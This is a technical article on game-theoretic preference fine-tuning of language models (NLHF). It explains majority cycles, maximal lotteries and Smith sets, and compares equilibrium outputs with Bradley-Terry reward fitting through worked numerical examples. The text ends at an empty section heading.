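# Cyclic Majorities in Game-Theoretic Fine-Tuning of Language Models: What the Game Outputs and Whose Preferences It Reflects

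## Pairwise votes, majority cycles and the fine-tuning game

Once a language model has learned to continue text, its developers use preference fine-tuning to adjust it so that people like its answers better. The data are usually comparisons, in which a person reads a question and two candidate answers and picks one. Reward-based fine-tuning, commonly known as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), converts these comparisons into one score per answer and then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method of the same name (NLHF) that does not use scores. Two copies of the model compete to give the answer that more people would prefer. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

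When one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the equilibrium of the competition is to give that answer every time. But majorities can also form a cycle, in which a first answer beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The equilibrium is then typically a probability distribution over several answers. Voting theorists worked out this distribution decades before anyone fine-tuned a language model, and much of what follows draws on their work.

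### Responses, policies and majorities

A prompt is the text a model receives, whether a single question or a whole conversation so far. A response is one complete answer to it, written y1, y2 and so on. A policy π is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y. A policy is mixed if it gives positive probability to more than one response, and its support is the set of responses with positive probability. The set of possible responses is enormous but finite if their length is capped, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes.

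For a given prompt, the pairwise preference P(y ≻ y') is the fraction of people who prefer y to y', or equivalently the chance that a randomly chosen person does. People who are indifferent count as half a vote for each side, so that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that comparison data follow this convention automatically if indifferent raters pick at random. Raters who tend to pick whichever response comes first would bias the data, so the order of the two responses has to be randomized.

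The margin of y over y' is P(y ≻ y') minus P(y' ≻ y). y beats y' if this margin is positive, meaning that a majority prefers y. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response. There can be at most one, since two of them would have to beat each other. A majority cycle is a sequence of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

The standard example has three responses and three groups, each a third of the population. The first group ranks the responses y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, the second y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1, and the third y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2. The first and third groups prefer y1 to y2, so P(y1 ≻ y2) = 2/3. Similarly, the first and second groups prefer y2 to y3, so P(y2 ≻ y3) = 2/3, and the second and third prefer y3 to y1, so P(y3 ≻ y1) = 2/3.

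| Share preferring the row to the column | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each person here has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined by majority vote. No response is a Condorcet winner, because each loses to one of the others by two to one.

A majority cycle can exist even when there is a Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with four responses in which y1 beats y2 with 51 percent, y2 beats y3 with 51 percent and y3 beats y1 with 54 percent, while y4 beats all three, with 53, 52 and 51 percent. Because y4 is the Condorcet winner, the cycle does not affect the choice of a best response. In voting theory, the Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses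 each of which beats every response outside the set. Here it contains only y4, but if y4 were removed, it would contain all three responses in the cycle.

Conversely, if there are no ties and no response is a Condorcet winner, there must be a majority cycle. Every response loses to some other response, so we can start from any response and repeatedly move to one that beats the current one. Because there are finitely many responses, this sequence must eventually revisit one. The responses from the first visit to the second, in reverse order, form a majority cycle.

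### What a score can represent

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the two steps of reward-based fine-tuning. Developers first fit a score r(y) to the comparisons, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, in which P(y ≻ y') = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))). Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 0.69 predicts a two-thirds majority. The fitting loss is the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))) over every recorded choice of y⁺ over y⁻, and minimising it gives the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developers then train the policy to earn a high expected score, less a penalty for drifting from the model they started with (the reference policy).

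For the three groups, the first step erases the cycle. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses by their average vote share against a randomly drawn rival, which voting theorists call the Borda score. Each of y1, y2 and y3 gets 2/3 of the vote against one rival and 1/3 against the other, which averages to 1/2 when rivals are drawn uniformly. All three scores are therefore equal, and the fitted model predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is two to one.

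Choosing different scores would not help. For a score r to represent a population, Liu and colleagues require only that r(y) exceed r(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y'. They allow a majority of any size and any formula linking scores to votes. Even with this deliberately weak requirement, they prove that a suitable score exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

One half of the proof takes a line. Around a cycle the scores would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2) > … > r(y1), which is impossible. For the other half, suppose there is no cycle. Some response must then be unbeaten, by the backward walk described above. Give it the highest score, set it aside, and look at the responses that remain. They contain no cycle either, so one of them is unbeaten among them; it gets the next score down, and so on until none is left. Whenever y beats y', y' cannot come out while y is still in,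 so y ends up with the higher score. (Liu and colleagues assume that there are no ties and argue slightly differently. The version here also covers ties, since their definition puts no condition on the scores of tied responses.)

Again assuming no ties, if there is a cycle of any length, there is also a cycle of three, so it is enough to check for those. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three responses, with y1 beating y2, y2 beating y3, and so on up to yr, which beats y1. If yr beats y2, leaving out y1 gives a shorter cycle. If y2 beats yr, then y1, y2 and yr form a cycle of three. Either way, the original cycle was not the shortest. This result can fail when there are ties. Suppose four equal groups hold the rankings y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y4, y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y4 ≻ y1, y3 ≻ y4 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 and y4 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3. Each response beats the next by three to one, and y4 beats y1 by the same margin. But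 y1 ties with y3 and y2 ties with y4, so the only cycle has length four.

The equivalence concerns only whether a score matching the majority votes exists. A cycle rules one out, but even without a cycle, Bradley-Terry fitting can produce a score that doesn't match them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people choosing among colours. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each of the others by three to two, so there is no cycle and a score with blue on top exists. But red has the highest Borda score (7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2), so a fitted reward puts red first. The Bradley-Terry formula can also get the percentages wrong when there is no cycle. If 60 percent prefer a to b and 60 percent prefer b to c, the formula requires about 69 percent to prefer a to c, but in a real population the figure might well be 55.

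### The preference game

NLHF keeps the pairwise table and drops the score. Each of two players picks a policy, π and π'. The model draws one response from each, and a randomly chosen person says which is better. The first player's payoff is the probability of winning this duel:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'), summed over all pairs y, y'.

The second player receives P(π' ≻ π), which is 1 minus that. The goal of training is a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent, that is, a solution of

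max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

Munos and colleagues average the payoff over prompts. If a policy can choose its distribution for each prompt independently, the game splits into one game per prompt, and each can be studied separately. A real network shares parameters across prompts, so it meets this condition only approximately.

The game is symmetric because both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping the policies swaps the payoffs. Any policy therefore wins exactly half the time against itself, since P(π ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π). An opponent can always hold the first player to 1/2 by copying their policy, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2.

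Without randomisation, there may be no policy that guarantees a win rate of 1/2. Suppose each player in the three-group example has to commit to a single response. Whichever response the first player names, the opponent can name the one that beats it, so the first player wins only a third of the time. The same player could win two thirds of the time by moving second.

Mixed policies remove that disadvantage, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The payoff is linear in π when π' is fixed and linear in π' when π is fixed, and the distributions over a finite set of responses form a closed, bounded, convex set. Under these conditions the theorem guarantees that the best payoff a player can secure by moving first equals the best that the opponent can hold the player to by moving first. Call the common number the value of the game. It is at most 1/2, since the second player can copy the first,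 and at least 1/2, since the first player can copy the second. So the value is 1/2, and there is at least one policy π* with

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every policy π'.

If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on cycles or Condorcet winners, so an equilibrium exists whatever the population's preferences are. A candidate only needs to be tested against single responses, because its result against a mixed opponent is an average of its results against single responses. Developers can also express the payoff as a margin by doubling the probability and subtracting 1. The two players' payoffs then add up to zero, the value becomes 0, and the equilibria don't change. In this sense, the preference game is a two-player zero-sum game.

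Munos and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a policy that "consistently" produces responses preferred to those of any alternative policy, which slightly overstates the guarantee. The policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any alternative on average, over random draws of both the responses and the person judging them. In the three-group example, for every response the policy could give, there is another that two thirds of people prefer. The guarantee also doesn't imply that half of the people are content with the distribution of responses as a whole, because one group's frequent wins can offset another's frequent losses.

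If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium puts all its probability on it. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, every equilibrium is mixed. Both statements apply to the game without regularisation. In practice, developers add a penalty for distance from the reference policy (KL regularisation), which changes the equilibrium.

### From voting theory to language models

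The Marquis de Condorcet published his essay on majority decisions in 1785, and his disagreement with the Chevalier de Borda, who ranked candidates by points, dates from the same period. Condorcet's principle selects the majority winner when one exists, but provides no choice when a cycle leaves no winner. According to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Germain Kreweras was the first to propose using a lottery in such cases, in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently arrived at the same idea in 1984 and studied it in more detail. The resulting distribution, now called a maximal lottery, has an expected margin of zero or more against every other distribution. Kreweras counted only which side won each pair, while Fishburn allowed a family of payoffs that includes the margins themselves, and this choice can change the probabilities. Economists, mathematicians,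 political scientists and computer scientists each rediscovered the idea later.

Brandl and colleagues also supply the best-known argument for maximal lotteries, which rests on two consistency requirements. First, if two separate electorates would both choose a certain lottery, their union should choose it too. Second, adding near-copies of one candidate should not change the probabilities of the other candidates, and the copies should divide their joint share as they would in a contest among themselves. Under mild background conditions, no rule without lotteries meets both requirements, and the maximal lottery is the only rule with lotteries that does. Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a president this way would be highly controversial, and they suggest more modest uses, such as colleagues deciding every day where to have lunch. A language model that answers the same prompt thousands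 of times seems closer to the lunch case, though each user may see only one of the answers.

Maximal lotteries reached machine learning through research on search engines. In the dueling bandits problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. For example, a search engine can blend two rankings of documents and record which one the user favours. Most earlier work had assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption and looked for what they named the von Neumann winner, a randomised choice that beats or ties every alternative. It is the same as the maximal lottery, except that each duel is scored as +1 or −1. One of their algorithms finds it by running two copies of a learner against each other. They took this approach from earlier work on "sparring", and it is closely related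 to the self-play that developers now use on language models.

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the game to language models without drawing on the voting literature for the solution. Maura-Rivero and colleagues made the connection by proving that the NLHF objective yields a maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random. Halpern and colleagues give the conditions as a fixed prompt, a finite set of candidate responses and no regularisation. In a small experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues drew 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population with cyclic preferences over red, green and blue, and trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour. The copy trained by self-play named each colour about a third of the time, while the copy trained on a fitted reward named green with probability one, though nothing in the population's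 preferences singled out green. Because the response space contained only three words, the experiment is closer to a check of the theory than to evidence about real fine-tuning.

When no response is a Condorcet winner, the game still has a solution, but the proof that one exists does not show which responses get positive probability, how much each gets, or whether a training run ends up near that solution. It is also an open question whether the solution reflects the diversity of the people who voted. Munos and colleagues argue that in some situations it is "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences" than the output of a reward model. Liu and colleagues write of "preserving minority preferences", which they count as achieved when at least two responses keep positive probability. A policy can pass that test and still fail stricter ones, which might require each response to appear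 as often as people favour it, or every group to do tolerably well under the mixture.

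## The output when three responses form a cycle

Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, a mixed equilibrium must include at least three responses. A cycle of three is therefore the simplest case in which the game outputs a mixture, and a few lines of algebra give the probabilities.

### The formula

Suppose y1 beats y2 by a margin a, y2 beats y3 by a margin b, and y3 beats y1 by a margin c, all positive. Measured in margins, the value of the game is 0. A policy with probabilities p1, p2 and p3 is therefore an equilibrium policy exactly when its expected margin against each single response is at least 0:

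- against y1: c·p3 − a·p2 ≥ 0
- against y2: a·p1 − b·p3 ≥ 0
- against y3: b·p2 − c·p1 ≥ 0

Multiply the first line by b, the second by c and the third by a, then add them. Every term on the left cancels. Three non-negative numbers that add up to zero must all be zero, so a·p2 = c·p3, a·p1 = b·p3 and b·p2 = c·p1. Only one set of probabilities satisfies these equations:

(p1, p2, p3) = (b, c, a) / (a + b + c).

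So the equilibrium is unique and all three responses have positive probability. Surprisingly, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The probability of y1, for example, is proportional to b, the margin between y2 and y3. If y1's margin over y2 grows and nothing else changes, y3 becomes more likely, while y1 and y2 both become less likely and keep the same ratio to each other. This happens because a larger margin makes y1 a better reply to any policy that contains y2. The policy then needs more y3, which beats y1, to hold an opponent who plays y1 to an even score.

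*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a process that helps to picture this. Fill an urn with balls, each labelled with a response. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls, picks the better response, relabels the other ball to match and puts both back. On average, y2 balls become y1 balls at a rate proportional to a·p1·p2, y3 balls become y2 balls at a rate proportional to b·p2·p3, and y1 balls become y3 balls at a rate proportional to c·p1·p3. The shares stay constant on average when these three products are equal, which happens at the equilibrium probabilities, where each product is abc/(a + b + c)². A larger a turns y2 balls into y1 balls faster, which leaves more y1 balls that can become y3 balls. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the urn is large and someone occasionally relabels a ball at random, the long-run distribution of winners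 comes close to a maximal lottery. Without the random relabelling, all labels except one would eventually disappear.

### A worked example

Suppose 45 percent of people rank y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 (group 1), 35 percent rank y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 (group 2), and 20 percent rank y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 (group 3).

| Share preferring the row to the column | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| y2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
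| y3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The margins are a = 0.30, b = 0.60 and c = 0.10. They add up to 1, so the output is (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). Each response wins exactly half its comparisons with this mixture:

- y1: 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.50
- y2: 0.60 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.50
- y3: 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.50

An opponent therefore has no profitable reply.

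The margins add up to 1 because every person here agrees with two of the three majorities. If the population has only these three rankings and no group is as large as half, the probabilities are 1 − 2g3 for y1, 1 − 2g1 for y2 and 1 − 2g2 for y3, where g1, g2 and g3 are the groups' shares of the population. Each response's probability therefore depends only on the size of the group that ranks it second.

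Suppose 10 of the 45 percent hold y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 instead. Then y1 beats y2 with only 55 percent, the other two margins stay the same, and the output is (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). If those people then put y1 first, the population is again the one in the original example. y1 has gained supporters and lost none, yet its probability falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The probability of y3 rises from 0.125 to 0.30, although nobody has changed its place in their ranking.

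Adding a third response also changes how often the model outputs the other two. If y1 and y2 were the only candidates, y1 would win 65 to 35 and the model would never output y2. Adding y3 raises the probability of y2 from 0 to 0.10. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses the version with three equal groups, where the rise is from 0 to 1/3, to prove that the maximal lottery is not "regular". Under a regular rule, a new option never makes an existing option more likely. Removing a response that the model rarely outputs can have an even larger effect. Without y2, the model would output y3 every time, because y3 beats y1.

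### Reward-based fine-tuning on the same votes

With unlimited data and a free score for each response, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for pairs drawn uniformly at random, a condition that matters here. They add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best fit exists. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace the identity behind the result to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments, which long predates language models.

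At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that each response's average predicted vote share equals its average vote share in the data. The predicted average for a response y is σ(r(y) − r(z)) averaged over its rivals z, where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. This average rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average in the data must have a higher score. The model can match these averages and still mispredict individual contests.

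In the example, y1's vote shares against its two rivals add up to 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.10, y2's to 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15, and y3's to 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75. When we solve for the scores, y2's is about 0.07 above y1's, and y1's is about 0.48 above y3's.

| Contest | Actual share for the first response | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| y1 against y2 | 65% | 48% |
| y2 against y3 | 80% | 63% |
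| y3 against y1 | 55% | 38% |

For each response, the predictions for its two contests add up to the right total, but two of the three predicted majorities are reversed. According to the fitted scores, y2 narrowly beats y1, but it actually loses by 30 points.

If training then maximises the score with no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the model outputs y2 every time. The size of y2's lead, here 0.07, makes no difference. The equilibrium of the game has y2 only 10 percent of the time, and an opponent who always played y1 would win 65 percent of comparisons with the reward-tuned model. One argument for y2 is that only 20 percent of people rank it last, compared with 35 percent for y1 and 45 percent for y3. This fits Halpern and colleagues' description of Borda scoring as favouring breadth of acceptability over strength in particular contests. The two methods disagree because reward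 maximisation selects the response with the best average against a fixed set of rivals, while the game's equilibrium is a policy that no rival can beat.

The choice of y2 also depends on how the developers sample the comparisons. If they draw both candidates independently from the same distribution, which need not be uniform, a response's average vote share is weighted by how often each rival is drawn, with a response counted as tying with itself. y2 then scores above y1 only if y3 makes up more than 30 percent of the candidates. Under uniform sampling, y3 makes up a third, just above this threshold. If y3 made up a quarter of the candidates, and y1 and y2 split the rest equally, y1 would get the top score and the fully optimised model would output y1 every time.

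The threshold of 30 percent is also the probability of y3 in equilibrium. This is because every response wins half its comparisons with the equilibrium mixture, so comparisons sampled from that mixture would lead to three equal scores. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce the votes exactly, some change in the sampling distribution changes the gaps between the fitted scores. With unlimited data, a model that predicts each pairwise vote directly avoids this problem, because the share who prefer y1 to y2 is 65 percent however often the pair is sampled.

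According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers discard the percentages before fitting and record only which response won the majority. Under uniform sampling, the fitted scores then rank responses by the number of contests they win. Each response in a three-way cycle wins one contest and loses one, so their scores are equal and maximising the score does not favour any of them.

### What happens near a tie

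The formula applies only while all three margins are positive. Suppose group 1 grows to close to half the population, with groups 2 and 3 near 30 and 20 percent.

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Output (y1, y2, y3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 30.05% | 20.05% | (0.599, 0.002, 0.399) |
| 50.1% | 29.95% | 19.95% | (1, 0, 0) |

In the first row, y3 still narrowly beats y1, so the cycle holds. In the second row, y1 beats both other responses, so it is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Between the two rows, one person in 500 changes sides, which changes 40 percent of the model's answers.

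At exactly 50, 30 and 20 percent, y1 and y3 tie, and the three conditions no longer determine a single policy. They require only p2 = 0 and p1 ≥ 0.6, so every mixture of y1 and y3 from (0.6, 0, 0.4) to (1, 0, 0) is an equilibrium. Brandl and colleagues describe the simplest case, with two responses. The majority's choice gets probability 1 on either side of an even split, and every mixture is allowed at the even split. Brandl and Brandt write that the set of maximal lotteries depends continuously on people's preferences. This holds in the sense that as preferences approach the tie from either side, any limit of the equilibria is an equilibrium at the tie. But a model can have only one policy at a time, and no rule for choosing among the equilibria prevents the policy from jumping at the tie.

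Exact ties are rare. The equilibrium is unique whenever an odd number of people each have a strict ranking, and Brandl and colleagues show that the populations with more than one equilibrium form a negligible set. But developers only have estimates of the vote shares, so near a tie, a developer with an ordinary dataset can't know which row of the table applies. With 1,000 comparisons of y1 and y3, the standard error of the estimated share is about 1.6 percentage points, and it would take about a million comparisons to tell 50.1 percent from 50 percent with reasonable confidence.

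The mistake would barely lower the model's win rate, though. If group 1 is at 50.1 percent and the model uses (0.6, 0, 0.4) anyway, its win rate is at least 49.96 percent against any opponent. The difference between the two policies matters for reasons that the payoff leaves out, such as whether people ever see y3.

How much a jump in the output matters depends on what the tied responses say. Language models can word the same answer in many ways, and people will often be split almost evenly between two wordings. Suppose y1 has a paraphrase that everyone ranks next to it, and 50.1 percent prefer the paraphrase. The maximal lottery divides y1's 0.60 probability between the two as if they were the only candidates, so the paraphrase gets all of it. This jump is harmless because both wordings give the same answer, but if y1 and y3 are opposing answers to a moral question, a similar jump between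 them changes what the model tells people.

The output is also sensitive to small changes in the margins within the cycle. It depends only on the ratios of the margins, so a population split 50.5 to 49.5 in every contest has the same equilibrium as one split two to one. In the closely split population, raising y1's share against y2 from 50.5 to 51.5 percent triples that margin and moves the output from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The change is continuous, but a survey error of one percentage point would be enough to cause it.

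Reward-based fine-tuning also jumps, but at different points. In the table above, it outputs y1 in both rows. In the 45/35/20 example, y1 overtakes y2 as the top-scoring response when group 2 falls below a third of the population. If 2 percent of the population moved from group 2 to group 1, the reward-tuned model would switch from always outputting y2 to always outputting y1. The game's equilibrium would shift only from (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) to (0.60, 0.06, 0.34). Oddly, the increase would go to y3, which the people who moved now rank last instead of second.

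### The three-type example of Munos and colleagues

Munos and colleagues use this contrast to argue that the game's solution is less sensitive than the reward-based one to small changes in the population. Their example has three types of people. Each type has a firm view on one pair of responses and splits evenly on the other two. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 each make up 1/3 + ε/2.

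| Probability of preferring | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y2 to y1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 − ε/2 |
| y1 to y3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 + ε/4 |
| y3 to y2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 + ε/4 |

No single person with a consistent ranking could have the preferences of type 1, even allowing for ties, because someone who is indifferent between y3 and each of the others should also be indifferent between y1 and y2. But a group can have them if, for example, half its members rank y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y1 and the other half rank y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3. All of them then prefer y2 to y1, and they split evenly on the other two pairs.

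The cycle runs the other way from the one above: y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2. The margins are 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2, in that order, the same as the shares of the three types. The game outputs each response with a probability equal to the margin of the contest it is not in, which gives 1/3 + ε/2 for y1, 1/3 + ε/2 for y2 and 1/3 − ε for y3. This agrees with the result Munos and colleagues state. Under the reward-based method, each response's vote shares against its two rivals sum to 1 + 3ε/4 for y1, 1 − 3ε/4 for y2 and 1 for y3. The fully optimised model therefore outputs only y1 when ε is slightly above zero and only y2 when it is slightly below.

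Munos and colleagues correctly say that the equilibrium varies smoothly with ε near 0. Its probabilities are linear functions of ε over the whole range the paper considers, from −1/3 to 1/3. But the example cannot produce a jump, because one type alone decides each contest and the cycle therefore lasts as long as all three types exist. The closest it comes is at the endpoint ε = 1/3, where type 1 disappears and y1 ties with y2. There the formula gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), but always answering y1 is also an equilibrium. The family doesn't include populations beyond that tie. The 50/30/20 example crosses such a tie, and there the equilibrium jumps while the reward-based output doesn't change. The smoothness claim therefore holds for small changes within a cycle but fails as a general comparison of the two methods.

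Munos and colleagues also base their claim about diversity on this example, since each type prefers a different response. By average support within each type, type 1 favours y2, type 2 favours y1 and type 3 favours y3. At ε = 0, the probability of each response matches the size of the type that favours it. But when ε rises to 0.1, type 3 grows from 33 to 38 percent of the population, while the probability of y3 falls from 33 to 23 percent.

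## Which responses keep positive probability in larger sets

When the only responses are three that form a cycle, all three get positive probability. Most prompts allow far more than three responses, and in a larger set a response can belong to a cycle and still get zero probability. Whether it gets any depends first on which pairwise contests it wins and then on the sizes of the margins.

### When the output is a single response

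Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two responses tie, a policy that always gives the same response is an equilibrium if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. They also prove that, under the same assumption, the game has no other equilibrium when a Condorcet winner exists.

The proof uses only the fact that an equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with every response. If an equilibrium policy always gives y*, then at least half of people prefer y* to each other response. Without ties, this means more than half do, so y* is a Condorcet winner. Conversely, if y* is a Condorcet winner, it wins more than half its comparisons with any other response and exactly half with itself, so always giving y* is an equilibrium policy. It is the only one, because any other policy sometimes gives a different response. Against y*, such a policy wins half the time when it gives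 y* and less than half the time when it doesn't, so it wins less than half overall.

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, every equilibrium is therefore mixed. In the 50/30/20 population, y1 tied with y3, so y1 was not a Condorcet winner, but always giving y1 was still one of the equilibria.

A cycle alone does not guarantee a mixture. In the earlier example, y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, but y4 beats them with 53, 52 and 51 percent, respectively. Without y4, the margins around the cycle are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, and the formula for three responses gives the mixture (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Against this mixture, y4 wins 52 percent of comparisons, and that small lead is enough to move all the probability to y4.

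A mixture of two responses can't be an equilibrium either, because one of the two beats the other, and an opponent who always plays the stronger one wins more than half the time. For the same reason, no response in the support of a mixed equilibrium can beat all the others. The support must therefore contain a majority cycle, by the argument that derived a cycle from the absence of a Condorcet winner, and a cycle needs at least three responses.

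### Layers of responses

Liu and colleagues also show that, without ties, any set of responses can be divided into ranked layers in exactly one way. Each layer is either a single response or a group with a cycle that includes all its members. Every response in a higher layer beats every response in a lower one. In the example above, y4 is the top layer and the other three responses form the second.

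We can find the layers by starting from the longest majority cycle. If there is no cycle, each response is a layer by itself. Suppose a response z outside the cycle beat some of its members and lost to others. Then somewhere in the cycle, a member that beats z would come just before one that loses to z, and inserting z between them would make a longer cycle. So z either beats every member of the cycle or loses to every member.

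Now take a response x that beats the whole cycle and a response w that loses to all of it. If w beat x, we could go round the cycle, continue to w, then to x, and return to the start, which would again be a longer cycle. So x beats w. The cycle is therefore one layer, and repeating the procedure on the responses above it and below it gives the rest. (Liu and colleagues start from a cycle that no single response can extend. The last step needs slightly more, because adding two responses at once might still work, and the longest cycle rules that out.)

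The top layer is the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. It is the smallest because a cycle runs through the whole layer, so any smaller part of the layer includes a response that loses to one outside that part.

Every equilibrium policy gives positive probability only to responses in the Smith set. Suppose an equilibrium policy π gives some probability to responses outside the set. If π gave only such responses, any member of the set would beat it. Otherwise, let the opponent copy π but redraw whenever the response falls outside the set. When π gives a member of the set, both players are drawing from the same distribution, so the opponent wins half the time. When π gives a response outside the set, the opponent wins more than half the time. The opponent therefore wins more than half the time overall, which is impossible against an equilibrium policy.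 This argument works even if some responses tie, but it requires the payoff to be the win probability itself, and the result fails for some transformed payoffs.

Under the theorem, a response can have a great deal of support and still get no probability. If 49 percent of people rank a response first and the other 51 percent rank it last, it loses to every other response and is left out of the equilibrium, no matter how many of the others have positive probability.

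### A cycle of four responses

A response must be in the Smith set to have positive probability, but being in the set does not guarantee it. Liu and colleagues show this with four responses that form a single cycle, in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1. In the other two contests, y3 beats y1 and y2 beats y4. Every majority is two to one.

| Share preferring the row to the column | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
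|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Each of the first three responses wins half its comparisons with this mixture, while y4 wins only (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9. No equilibrium can include y4 because y3 does just as well against y1 and y2 and also beats y4 directly. If an equilibrium policy gave y4 any probability, y4 would have to win half its comparisons with that policy. But y3 would then win more than half, so the policy would not be an equilibrium. The same argument shows that a response gets no probability if everyone prefers one particular alternative to it.

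Three equal groups of people can produce this table in more than one way:

- One possibility is y4 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y4 ≻ y1 and y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y4. A third of people then rank y4 first and the model never outputs it, while nobody ranks y1 first and the model outputs it a third of the time.
- Another is y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y4, y2 ≻ y4 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 and y3 ≻ y4 ≻ y1 ≻ y2, where nobody ranks y4 first.

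The game's payoff depends only on the pairwise table, so the output is the same for both populations.

Liu and colleagues present the example to show that the support can be smaller than a Smith set of more than three responses. When the Smith set has four responses, the support is almost always smaller. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proves that a unique equilibrium has an odd number of responses in its support. If the Smith set has four responses and the equilibrium is unique, exactly one of them gets zero probability.

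The reason lies in the linear algebra of the margins. Each response in the support must break even against the policy. If one fell short, another would have to come out ahead, since the policy ties with itself, and an opponent could exploit that. The probabilities therefore solve a set of linear equations, one for each response in the support, in which every expected margin equals zero. The table of coefficients is skew-symmetric: the margin of y over y' is minus the margin of y' over y. The rank of such a table is always even. If the support has an even number of responses, the equations therefore have either no solution except zero or at least two independent solutions. In the second case, we can shift the probabilities slightly along another solution and still have an equilibrium, so the original was not unique. (A response outside the support that also breaks even could spoil the shift,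 but Brandl shows that the equilibrium isn't unique in that case either.)

A population has to be finely balanced for four responses to share the probability. Here is one that is.

| Share preferring the row to the column | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| y2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| y3 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| y4 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

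Giving each response a quarter of the probability is an equilibrium, and so are (1/8, 1/2, 0, 3/8), (3/8, 0, 1/2, 1/8) and every mixture of those two. If y1's share against y2 rises from 53 to 53.1 percent, only (3/8, 0, 1/2, 1/8) remains an equilibrium. If it falls to 52.9 percent, the output is about (0.13, 0.51, 0, 0.37). A change of 0.2 percentage points therefore moves about half of the model's answers from y2 to y3, although every majority stays the same. The output also jumps near a tie in the three-response case, but this jump involves no tie between responses.

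### How many responses can share the probability

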